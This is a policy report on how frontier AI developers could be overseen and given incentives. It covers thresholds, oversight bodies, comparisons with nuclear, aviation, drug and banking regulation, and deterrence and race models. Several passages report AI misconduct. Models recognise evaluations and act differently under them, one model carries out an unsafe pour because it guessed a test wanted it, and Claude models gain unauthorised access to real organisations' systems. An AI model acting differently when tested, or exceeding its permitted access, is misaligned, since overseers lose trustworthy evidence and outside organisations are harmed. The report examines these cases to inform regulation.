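# Who should govern frontier AI developers, and how rewards and penalties could make them comply

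## Frontier developers, the bodies that could oversee them, and what an incentive must do

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the limit of current capability. Governing such a company means getting it to test its models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and misuse, and hold back any model that fails its tests, even when the delay costs money or lets a rival get ahead. Governments do some of this through law. Insurers, auditors, investors, customers and the company's own staff can also help, though their powers and motives differ from those of governments.

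### Which companies count

Researchers often define frontier models by what they can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. Lawmakers prefer quantities that a company can find in its own records. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law of 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps). Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that House members of both parties put forward in July 2026, uses the same threshold for operations but also sorts developers by spending. Its top tier begins at $5 billion in revenue plus $10 billion in AI development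 spending over three years, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

A spending threshold can miss a capable developer that spends relatively little. The leading Chinese labs have fewer resources than the largest American companies but still compete with them on capability, so the research group Epoch AI treats them as frontier developers in principle.

Few companies count as frontier developers on any definition. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) names five developers, all American, as having the most computing power in 2025 and 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, on "the handful of companies" it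 would cover. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the same five probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably runs smaller or freely downloadable models and the systems that choose what people see on social media. Rules for frontier developers therefore cover the most capable models but leave out a great deal of other AI.

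Having few frontier developers helps a regulator, who can know each one by name, but makes work harder for an auditor, who has very few clients to choose from, and for an insurer, who has few cases from which to work out a price.

### Why customers' demand is too weak

Customers push developers towards some kinds of safety. A bank that buys a coding agent loses money when the agent deletes the bank's files, so it will pay more for an agent that does this less often. This pressure weakens when the harm falls on people who aren't customers. If a criminal uses a model's help to release a pathogen, most of the dead will be people who never bought anything from the developer. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people who did not agree to bear it and are not compensated for it.

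The externalities are large. Recent US laws and bills use the term "catastrophic risk". The FRONTIER Act defines this as a foreseeable, material risk that a model will materially contribute to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the Act, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

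A precaution can be worth its price to the world but not to the developer. Suppose, using invented figures, that a precaution costs $100 million and removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would cost the world $1 trillion. It saves the world $1 billion on average, ten times its price. If the developer and its customers would bear only $20 billion of the loss, the precaution saves them just $20 million on average, and a company that counts only those losses will not buy it. Courts can make the developer pay for some of the remaining harm, but only up to what it owns. Beyond that point the company is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the full damages and is not deterred by the part it cannot pay.

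Even customers who care about strangers have trouble telling a careful developer from a careless one. Brundage and colleagues describe the result as adverse selection, in which careful developers have higher costs while less cautious ones can make similar safety claims for less. In the same paper, they point to a conflict of interest inside each company, where managers who want an early launch also help decide whether a model is safe enough to launch.

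Competition also discourages developers from slowing down. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that each laboratory can slow only its own work, so a company that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. They think buyers, insurers and owners could reverse this pressure by refusing to deal with laboratories that cannot show who has the power to stop a release. Without such refusals, they concede, the first company to improve its governance "pays for governance and gets nothing in return". They infer this from incentives and have not measured it, but it fits what customers can see and what they pay for.

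Developers do, however, have a stake in their rivals' safety, because a single disaster can damage a whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident did to nuclear power. But because they share this stake, each may hope that the others will pay for the precautions.

### Standards, incentives and evidence

If the market will not supply enough safety, companies need more reasons to provide it than they already have. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* that governing frontier AI requires standards for safety and security, incentives for the leading developers to follow them, and evidence that they are doing so.

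Brundage defines a standard as a detailed, agreed account of what counts as safe and secure enough, comparable to the limits on contaminants in food. Regulators, industry bodies or private organisations could write one. His preferred incentive is a federal law that fines companies for breaking specific standards and encourages them to report their mistakes honestly, though he would add private pressure such as lower insurance premiums for companies that meet a higher standard. Evidence can come from what a company publishes, from outside assessors who see confidential material, or from staff who are free to report wrongdoing. Brundage adds that where whistleblowers have strong protection, silence is informative, because somebody would probably have reported a flagrant violation.

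Each element of the triad depends on the others. A fine does little if nobody can detect the violation, and it may fall hardest on companies that report their own failures. The public learns little from a detailed audit against a vague standard. Brundage lists three needs beyond the triad: technical safety work, society's resilience to misuse and accidents, and ways to identify the leading developers.

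### Five jobs and who could do them

Overseeing frontier developers involves five jobs: setting the standard, checking compliance, imposing consequences, paying for losses, and raising the alarm about dangers that outsiders cannot yet see. The FRONTIER Act offers one way to divide them. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would write the rules. The largest developers would each have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a government-licensed private body that assesses whether a developer keeps risk at an acceptable level. The US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general could seek penalties. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The official summary includes no scheme for compensating victims, so compensation would still depend on the courts and any insurance the developer held.

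Every candidate for governing frontier AI developers has a weakness, including the developers themselves. Developers know their own models best, and they already publish safety frameworks that say which dangers they test for, what thresholds they set and what they do when a model reaches one. But Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* that outsiders cannot easily tell from a company's statements whether it has fully put its safeguards in place. Regulators can compel a company to act, but they risk regulatory capture, in which their decisions come to favour the firms they regulate.

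Insurers have their own money at stake, so they have reason to demand precautions. But insuring developers can also create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Developers could instead set up a mutual insurer, which they would own and use to share one another's losses. Neither arrangement copes well with tail risk, the risk of a very unlikely loss too large for any company or ordinary insurer to pay.

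| Actor | Jobs it could do | What it could gain | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Set internal standards; test their own models; pay damages; report incidents | Revenue, customers' trust, a lead over rivals | Time and market share; fines; the whole industry's reputation |
| Government regulators | Set binding standards; inspect; fine or halt; pay for losses beyond private means | Public safety and public confidence | Credibility, after a disaster or after needless delay |
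| Private verifiers | Check compliance; refer dangers to regulators | Fees and a reputation for rigour | A client if too strict; a licence if too lax |
| Insurers | Set conditions for cover; check them; raise premiums or refuse cover; pay claims | Premiums and a new market | Very large claims |
| Investors and customers | Ask for audits; withhold money or orders | Returns; products they can rely on | Their investment or their own operations |
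| Employees | Object internally; warn authorities or the public | A safer product and a clear conscience | Jobs, shares and careers |
| Civil society | Help write standards; test public products; publicise dangers; press for sanctions | Protection for people outside the market | Scarce funds and access to companies |

The bodies in this table that know the most about a developer are seldom independent of it. Employees can see problems long before a regulator does, but they can lose their jobs for reporting them. SB 53 bars retaliation against "covered employees", whom Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes as staff who assess, manage or address critical safety incidents. An engineer with other duties could see the same danger and not be covered. Civil society groups have no sales to protect, but they usually have to work with public products and published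 information. Verifiers can see more, but they depend on a developer for access and often for money. Brundage and colleagues compare this with Enron and Wirecard, where auditing failed and the auditors drew much of their revenue from a few large clients. Verifiers could be in the same position, because frontier developers are also few and large.

### Kinds of incentive

An incentive can be a reward, such as a lower insurance premium for a developer that passes a demanding audit, or a penalty, such as the FRONTIER Act's fine of up to $1 million per violation per day. It can apply before any harm occurs. The same bill, for example, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It can also apply afterwards, as when a court orders a company to compensate the people it injured. The state provides public incentives, such as a defence contract open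 only to developers that accept an audit. Private incentives come from other parties, such as a bank that refuses a loan until it has seen the audit report.

These categories overlap. A safe harbor, for example, is legal protection for a company that meets a stated standard. The legislature offers it in advance as a reward, and the company benefits from it after an accident, when somebody sues. Timing matters more here than in most industries because damages for a catastrophe may exceed what the developer can pay, and no payment can bring back people who died. Incentives that work before an accident avoid that problem, but whoever applies them has to judge a danger that has not yet caused harm, which takes much better evidence than a court needs to judge an accident afterward.

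Brundage wants several independent incentives in place at once, partly because companies fear different things. A developer that cares little about its insurance premium may worry a great deal about litigation. Several sources of pressure are also harder to capture than one.

### Where proposals really disagree

AI policy proposals can be compared by the assumptions that must hold for each one to work, which is more useful than treating the debate as a contest between regulation and freedom. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies this method to five American proposals from 2023 and 2024: OpenAI's account of its own practices, a plan from three civil society groups, a paper by 24 scholars, California's vetoed bill SB 1047, and a framework from four US senators. For each proposal,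 it covers which risks matter, who should have primary oversight, who receives tasks and whether they can carry them out, and whether the proposed tools would achieve the goal.

Most of the five plans start from catastrophic risk, while the civil society plan concentrates on consumer protection, civil rights and competition. Four give government the larger share of oversight, and OpenAI's gives it to industry. This difference is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI was describing its internal policies, and a company can follow such policies while also answering to a regulator.

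The five proposals agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. All of them rely on safety frameworks or standards, information sharing among developers, users and government, and disclosure by companies. They differ over which other tools to use. The scholars and the senators would require licences for some frontier models, but SB 1047 would not have. Only SB 1047 assumed that a developer can shut a model down completely. Narayanan and colleagues caution that omitting a tool from a proposal does not amount to opposing it, so their comparison cannot show how deep these differences go.

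Their question about capacity is probably the most revealing, because it exposes a weakness that rival proposals share. Four of the five assume that government has the talent for technical work such as setting standards, and four assume that outside auditors exist with the skill and access to examine frontier systems. Both assumptions are unsafe. According to Brundage and colleagues, frontier auditing in the full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025, and most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Qiao and colleagues looked at 24 countries in 2026 and found relatively stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits in fewer than 40 per cent of them, and for reporting incidents and near misses in about a quarter. Those scores rest on public information, so a country with good rules and weak enforcement could look better than it is.

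People who all want the government in charge can also disagree about which department should have the power. The FRONTIER Act would make the Secretary of Commerce the only federal official able to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Another bipartisan bill of July 2026, from Representative Ted Lieu, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Whichever department gets the power will need people who can tell within days, and perhaps hours, whether a model is dangerous enough to stop.

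## Why frontier AI is harder to regulate than nuclear power, aviation, medicines or banking

Regulators in older industries routinely decide whether something is too dangerous to continue. They ground aircraft, reject medicines and close banks, and they can usually defend the decision because six conditions hold well enough. People agree on a measure of "safe enough", tests predict how the product will behave in use, and past losses are on record. The product also has a clear point of release at which regulators can check it, regulators understand the product, and borders contain the activity. Frontier AI falls short on all six, though some gaps would be much easier to close than others.

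### A measure of "safe enough"

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of prompt death that people living nearby already face from other accidents. Engineers can work towards this goal without waiting for meltdowns. They collect failure rates for pumps, valves and generators, work out which combinations of failures could damage the reactor's core, and calculate how likely each combination is. The result is uncertain, but the operator and the inspector can at least argue about the same measure of risk.

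Nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for a frontier model, whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of learned values rather than on parts with known failure rates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that computer scientists cannot give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours.

Developers therefore choose their own limits. Some judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. If a careless company has already released a model that helps people make a pathogen, a second such model adds little risk and could pass, even though the total danger is far above what the public would accept. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) contrast this self-assessment with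 aviation, where Boeing would not decide alone whether an aircraft with a structural problem was ready to fly. They support the FRONTIER Act, but the contrast does not depend on the bill's merits.

### Tests that predict behaviour

Before a new airliner carries passengers, its maker must show that the wing can bear one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. Makers often do this by bending a real wing in a test rig. The result is useful because a wing under a given load bends in much the same way in the rig as in flight.

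A frontier model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would have correctly identified the evaluation about 76 per cent of the time and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest did best. The experiment measured whether models can tell the difference when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it.

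Evidence on how models act when they suspect a test is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, in which a model's covert behaviour increased when researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested and fell when they introduced such reasoning. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that runs from chat to the control of simulated robots, found that suspicion had no systematic effect on outcomes overall. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did act unsafely less often when it seemed suspicious, in 24 per cent of episodes compared with 39 per cent of the others. In hazardous tasks with visible reasoning, models appeared to suspect a test in 19 per cent of single-turn episodes, but in only 6 per cent of those where they controlled a robot step by step. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct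 answer, but then guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done" and carried out the pour.

If tests always overrated models by the same amount, a regulator could compensate by requiring a wider safety margin. Errors that vary in size and direction between models and tasks are much harder to allow for.

Tests can also mislead even when a model does not detect that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues describe language models that became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, after researchers trained them to sound warm. Their benchmark scores nevertheless stayed close to those of more reliable models. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute that low-budget tests can understate what a model could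 do in a cyberattack, and that the most informative tests may be expensive. If a law required developers to pass a test but did not specify how much computing power the tester must use, developers could therefore easily appear safe by passing a low-budget test.

Testing is still useful, because seeing a model do something dangerous in a test is good evidence that it can. But compliance usually depends on the model doing nothing dangerous in tests, which is much weaker evidence that it can't or won't.

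### A record of losses

Banks have decades of records on which kinds of borrowers default, and supervisors use those records to decide how much capital a bank must hold against its loans. Frontier AI has a short record, mostly about models that developers have since replaced.

Even a spotless record would be weak evidence of safety at first. Suppose five developers each operate for four years without a catastrophe, giving 20 developer-years in total. By a standard statistical rule, if nothing has happened in *n* years of operation, one can be 95 per cent confident only that the average rate is below about 3/*n* a year. In this example, that limit is about one catastrophe per developer every seven years. The rule also assumes that the danger stays constant, which is hard to believe when each generation of models can do more than the last.

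Companies may not know about their own near misses. After OpenAI disclosed a breach in July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Freedman and Hadfield stress that nobody had noticed the first three when they happened, and that no independent body would have found them if Anthropic had kept quiet. Aviation and nuclear regulators learn a great deal from near misses, but few countries have stable arrangements for collecting reports of them in AI.

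### A point of release

A drug company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the trial results. This is a good time to check the drug, because few people have taken it yet and its chemistry will not change afterwards.

Frontier models can be dangerous well before release. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they offer the public. A company might use such a system to write its security software or help train the next model, and the system could cause harm there even if it were never released. The OpenAI breach arose during internal training and testing, so a check at release would have come too late to prevent it.

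After release, developers also retrain their models, connect them to new tools and let them use more computing power on each answer. Any of these changes can add abilities that the original tests did not cover. Requiring a new check after every change would be unworkable, but if a regulator required checks only for new models, someone would have to define what counts as a new model.

### Rules that take years and institutes with little money

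The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 forced major late revisions, and the Act became law in 2024. By comparison, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 less than two months later, on 14 August, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Not every new version is a large step, but a rule that takes three years to write will apply to models that its drafters never saw.

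California's experience with SB 1047 shows how a technical rule can become outdated. The bill defined the models it covered largely by the computing power used to train them. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released early versions of o1, a model that improves its answers by using more computing power when a user asks a question. The smaller version, o1-mini, would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's training threshold, yet it could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

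Expert staff can make up for slow legislation by applying a general duty to a new product. The NRC, for example, stations its own inspectors at each US nuclear power plant. Car and medical device regulators can also buy the product, take it apart and predict its behaviour from published science, as Hadfield (2026) describes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*. Outsiders cannot do this with the most advanced AI models, because companies keep the models and the methods behind them secret.

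The best-known government testers of frontier AI are much smaller than the companies they examine. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has roughly 100 employees and £360 million of government backing. The institute counts more than 100 technical staff. They can earn up to £145,000 a year, excluding senior leaders, and many have turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. The institute has no regulatory power, and developers don't tell it how they train their top models.

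Its American counterpart, known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has less money and fewer staff. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of a two-year loan, which brings the 2026 total to about $15 million, and reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. Training a single leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. When a House committee was working on a bill about the American centre, Representative Jay Obernolte proposed raising its funding to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need, FedScoop reported in July 2026.

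Money could close a good part of this gap, because a hundred or so good people with access to the models can evidently find flaws that developers miss. The British testers broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and the New York Times reports that they have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. In the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, Transformer found several vulnerabilities credited to the British institute and none to the American one.

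Skilled testers still need the freedom to report what they find. In June, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports that the government had told the American centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. By November the centre had no permanent leader, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked the centre's staff to report informally to the White House. By contrast, car buyers can look up the results of government crash tests.

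### Borders

Banking is international, but a foreign bank generally needs a local regulator's permission to take deposits, and the regulator can withdraw that permission. Since 1988 the Basel accords have also given supervisors in many countries a common minimum for bank capital, which reduces what a bank can gain by moving to a country with laxer rules.

An open-weight model has no such gate. Its developer publishes the weights, the learned values that make up the model, and anyone can download, alter and run them. Z.ai published the weights of both its 2026 models. The American centre, now renamed, lists an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre can use that assessment to warn American users, but neither it nor Z.ai can recall the copies.

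Hadfield proposes a national register of advanced models, with penalties for commercial buyers that use an unregistered one. Foreign developers would then have to register to sell to a country's businesses, and suspending a registration would quickly cut off sales. This could work well for companies that want paying customers, but it would do little about a criminal who runs a downloaded model on rented machines.

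Foreign competition also weakens regulation at home. Governments increasingly treat AI as a strategic asset, so each has a reason to regulate its own developers lightly if it thinks others will do the same.

### The trouble with a handful of giants

With only five or ten companies to watch, an AI regulator could station inspectors at every one, as the NRC does at nuclear plants.

Because so few companies develop frontier AI, each has a lot of influence. Transformer reports that the US government's 2026 decision to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models came out of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and several business leaders. The American centre appears to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, but its evaluations seem to have had little effect on the outcome.

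Penalties are also harder to use against a company on which many others depend. Bengio and colleagues warn that a few models now support applications in health care, finance and education, so one fault can spread through all of them. They also warn that fixing a model already in use disrupts its users. A regulator considering suspending such a model would face the problem bank supervisors call "too big to fail". Each company also fears that a rival will overtake it during any pause.

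### Regulating the company instead of the model

Several of these difficulties come from regulating models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating developers instead, an approach they call entity-based regulation. Their illustrative rule would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

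Model-based regulation applies to models with some technical property, usually training computation above a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training computation is becoming harder to define and less informative. It is unclear, for example, whether it should include failed training runs or the computation used to produce artificial training data, and each definition gives companies a way to stay just under the threshold. Regulating models based on their dangerous abilities would be worse in one respect, because it would reward developers for not looking for those abilities.

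Use-based regulation applies to what people do with AI. But users can't detect a fault that arose in training, and the rules can apply very broadly. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a 2025 Texas bill might have required a small business to write an impact assessment if it advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

The older industries offer a precedent for each approach. US drug law regulates each product separately, which suits products that change slowly. US banking law largely regulates the institution, because a failure in a bank's processes can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier developer is more like a bank. A thief could steal its research secrets, an insider could sabotage its safety systems, or two models that are harmless separately could be dangerous together. Testing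 a single model would not reveal any of these risks.

Company-level duties also ease the problem of release. A developer could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities in the systems it is training, storing or using, and also before any decision likely to raise the risk sharply. Nobody would have to decide what counts as a new model. The duties could be as light as publishing information or as heavy as the licences and constant inspections that nuclear plants face.

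Ball and Ramakrishnan have a good answer to the objection that a developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. Banking and labour law already have ways of treating linked companies as one, and with so few candidates for regulation, the split would be obvious. They admit that they have no good answer if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, because many of the developers that matter would then spend far less than $1 billion.

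Their proposal addresses the lack of a clear point of release, and a spending threshold should remain useful longer than a technical one. But the regulator would still lack an agreed measure of safety and a dependable test, and the proposal cannot by itself reach a developer abroad. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act already borrow part of it by combining a computing threshold with a company's revenue or spending.

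### The case that regulators can start anyway

The older industries did not begin with these six conditions in place. The United States was licensing commercial reactors in the 1950s, about thirty years before the NRC adopted its safety goal. After a poisonous liquid antibiotic killed more than 100 people, the United States began requiring drug makers in 1938 to show that new medicines were safe, but it did not require proof that they worked until 1962. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older safety and accountability mechanisms and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. They add that banking supervision started as an agreement among the supervised banks and only later became law.

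Other writers doubt that AI needs special treatment. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call it a "normal technology" that will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and give institutions time to adapt. Existing law already covers a good deal. It prohibits fraud committed with a chatbot, for example, and lets victims sue developers, though they may struggle to show which company's decision caused the harm. Hadfield disagrees with the "normal technology" view because she expects AI to disrupt the methods of regulation themselves, for example by putting autonomous agents into markets whose laws assume that people and companies make the decisions.

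History supports starting to regulate before the science is settled. It is less reassuring about improving the rules later, because drug and aviation regulators learned largely from disasters that society could absorb. The 1937 antibiotic killed enough people to meet the FRONTIER Act's casualty threshold for a catastrophe, so regulators might learn from some AI catastrophes in the same way. An engineered pandemic would do far more harm before they could learn from it. Drug regulators also had 24 years between their first and second major reforms, and frontier developers would produce many generations of models in that time. Adapting ordinary law as cases arise is therefore a poor plan for rare, enormous harms, though it is reasonable for frequent, limited ones.

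| Condition | Comparison industry | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed measure of "safe enough" | Nuclear power: a numerical goal for the risk to people living nearby | Each developer sets its own thresholds; nobody can calculate the overall risk reliably |
| Tests that predict behaviour | Aviation: a wing bends in much the same way in a test rig as in flight | Models can often recognise tests, and cheap tests can understate their abilities |
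| Record of losses | Banking: decades of data on defaults | A short record of models since replaced, with some incidents unnoticed for months |
| Clear point of release | Medicines: approval before sale | Companies use models internally first and keep changing them after release |
| Regulator that understands the product | Nuclear power: resident inspectors at each plant | Small institutes with skilled staff, limited access and no power to compel |
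| Borders that contain the activity | Banking: local permission to take deposits and shared capital rules | Anyone can download an open-weight model, and governments fear falling behind |

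## How fines and rewards change a developer's choices

A safety rule changes what a developer does only if following it is worth more to the developer than breaking it. Fines and rewards can make following it the better choice. The calculation is simple for a single company but harder when it has rivals, because what the company gains by breaking a rule then depends on whether they break it too.

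### One developer and one rule

Suppose a developer can save $200 million by skipping a required safety test, and a regulator catches one such violation in ten. A $1 billion fine would cost the developer only $100 million on average, so a company that cared only about average profit would skip the test. The fine would have to exceed $2 billion to change that. The general condition for deterrence, which the economist Gary Becker made famous in 1968, is

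*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the regulator catches the violation, *F* is the penalty, and *G* is what the company gains by breaking the rule.

A regulator can therefore raise the fine or catch more violations. If it caught half of them, a fine of just over $400 million would be enough. Raising the fine costs the government less than hiring inspectors, but it also gives companies more reason to hide violations, which lowers *p*.

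Mistaken fines also weaken deterrence. If the regulator sometimes fines companies that obeyed the rules, obedience no longer fully protects them, and the condition for deterrence becomes (*p* − *q*) × *F* > *G*, where *q* is the chance of fining an obedient company. A regulator that catches half of all violators but also fines 40 per cent of obedient companies needs a fine of more than $2 billion to prevent the same $200 million violation. Mistaken fines are a real concern in frontier AI because tests of a model can give wrong results.

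A dollar of reward deters a violation as much as a dollar of fine if the company loses the reward when the regulator catches the violation. With a reward of *R* for following the rule, the condition for deterrence is *p* × (*F* + *R*) > *G*. But somebody has to pay for the reward, and it makes the industry more profitable, which may attract more developers.

### When the company cannot pay

When a company is judgment-proof, its assets take the place of *F* in the condition. A company worth $1.5 billion would lose no more from a $5 billion fine than from a $1.5 billion one. At a one-in-ten chance of detection, its expected loss from either fine is $150 million, which would not deter a violation worth $200 million.

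Frontier developers are rich enough to pay most fines, so this limit matters mainly for damages after a catastrophe. Suppose again that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion accident, but the developer owns only $300 billion and could prevent the accident with a $500 million precaution. The precaution still saves society $1 billion on average, but it saves the developer only $300 million, so the developer skips it. Raising the damages to $10 trillion wouldn't change this, because the developer can't pay more than it owns.

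A penalty for skipping the precaution can work where damages fail, because it has to make up only the $200 million difference between what the precaution costs the developer and what it saves. If inspectors would notice the omission a quarter of the time, a fine of just over $800 million would be enough, and the developer could easily pay it. A reward of more than $200 million for a verified precaution would also work, as might compulsory insurance with lower premiums for careful companies.

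There is good evidence that companies respond to this limit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites studies of environmental liability, including one of oil and gas drilling, that found strong signs of this response and improvements where governments required insurance. The economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out an opposite effect. If a company goes bankrupt, the money it spent on precautions would have gone to the victims anyway, so precautions cost it slightly less than they seem to. But this discount can't be larger than the chance of bankruptcy, so in the example it would take at most $500,000 off a $500 million precaution.

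### A race between two developers

Competition raises *G*, because a developer that skips safety work may also win a market that its rival would otherwise have taken. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a simple model of this, in which two developers race through *W* steps towards a prize, *B*, such as dominance of a new market. In each round, each developer chooses either SAFE, which costs *c* and moves it one step forward, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and moves it *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. The two also split each round's ordinary revenue, *b*, in proportion to their speeds.

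In the model, a careless developer risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of disaster is *p*ᵣ for a developer that always plays UNSAFE, half that for one that plays UNSAFE half the time, and zero for one that never does. If both developers finish at the same time, they share the prize.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, used this model to compare penalties with rewards. They considered developers that always make the same choice, which gives these average payoffs per round:

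| Developer's own strategy | Against a rival that is always SAFE | Against a rival that is always UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Always SAFE | *B*/(2*W*) + *b*/2 − *c* | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* |
| Always UNSAFE | (1 − *p*ᵣ) × [*sB*/*W* + *sb*/(*s* + 1)] | (1 − *p*ᵣ) × [*sB*/(2*W*) + *b*/2] |

A careless developer finishes in *W*/*s* rounds instead of *W*, so the prize is worth *s* times as much to it per round. A careful developer facing a careless one never gets the prize and earns only its small share of the ordinary revenue.

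The paper's standard values are a prize of 10,000, a race of 100 steps, revenue of 4 per round and a safety cost of 1. Suppose that carelessness doubles a developer's speed (*s* = 2) and carries a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Two careful developers then earn 51 each per round, and two careless ones earn about 31 each. If only one is careless, it earns about 61 and the careful one earns about 0.3. Each developer therefore earns more by being careless, whatever its rival does, so both end up with about 31 instead of 51. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who each follow their own interest both do worse than they could have.

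Under these payoffs, the penalty a regulator needs also depends on whether the developer's rival is careful. If the rival is careful, a developer gains about 10 per round by being careless, so an expected penalty of a little over 10 would deter it. If the rival is careless, the gain is about 30. A regulator that enforces a rule against only one of two competitors therefore needs about three times the penalty it would need if the other were already obeying.

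### When developers race against their common interest

The prize in this example is worth 100 per round and ordinary revenue only 4, so the terms in *b* and *c* barely matter. Without them, two careful developers earn *B*/(2*W*) each, and two careless ones earn (1 − *p*ᵣ) × *sB*/(2*W*). Being careful is better for the pair when 1 > (1 − *p*ᵣ) × *s*, which rearranges to

*p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/*s*.

To predict what developers will actually do, Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory. They imagine a population of 100 developers that race in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. In a large population, carefulness is more likely to take over from carelessness than the reverse if it earns more against an opponent equally likely to be careful or careless. Game theorists call such a strategy risk-dominant. Adding up each row of the table, again without *b* and *c*, gives *B*/(2*W*) for SAFE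 and (1 − *p*ᵣ) × 3*sB*/(2*W*) for UNSAFE. SAFE is ahead when

*p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

With *s* = 2, the two boundaries are 0.5 and about 0.83. When the chance of disaster is above 0.83, developers learn to be careful without a regulator. When it is below 0.5, they race, and on average this leaves them richer. Between 0.5 and 0.83, which the paper calls the dilemma zone, they race although all of them would do better by being careful. According to the paper, a short race needs regulation only in this zone.

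The dilemma zone contains two different problems. From 0.5 to 0.75, a developer earns more by being careless even if its rival is sure to be careful, so only a penalty or a reward can change its choice. From 0.75 to 0.83, a developer would earn more by being careful if it could count on its rival to do the same. It races only because it can't, so trustworthy evidence that the rival will be careful might be enough to change its choice.

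More competitors make the problem worse, because one careless developer can take the prize from all the careful ones. With *N* developers, the upper boundary becomes 1 − 1/(*N* × *H* × *s*), where *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. For five developers and *s* = 2, the upper boundary rises from 0.83 to about 0.96, while the lower boundary stays at 0.5.

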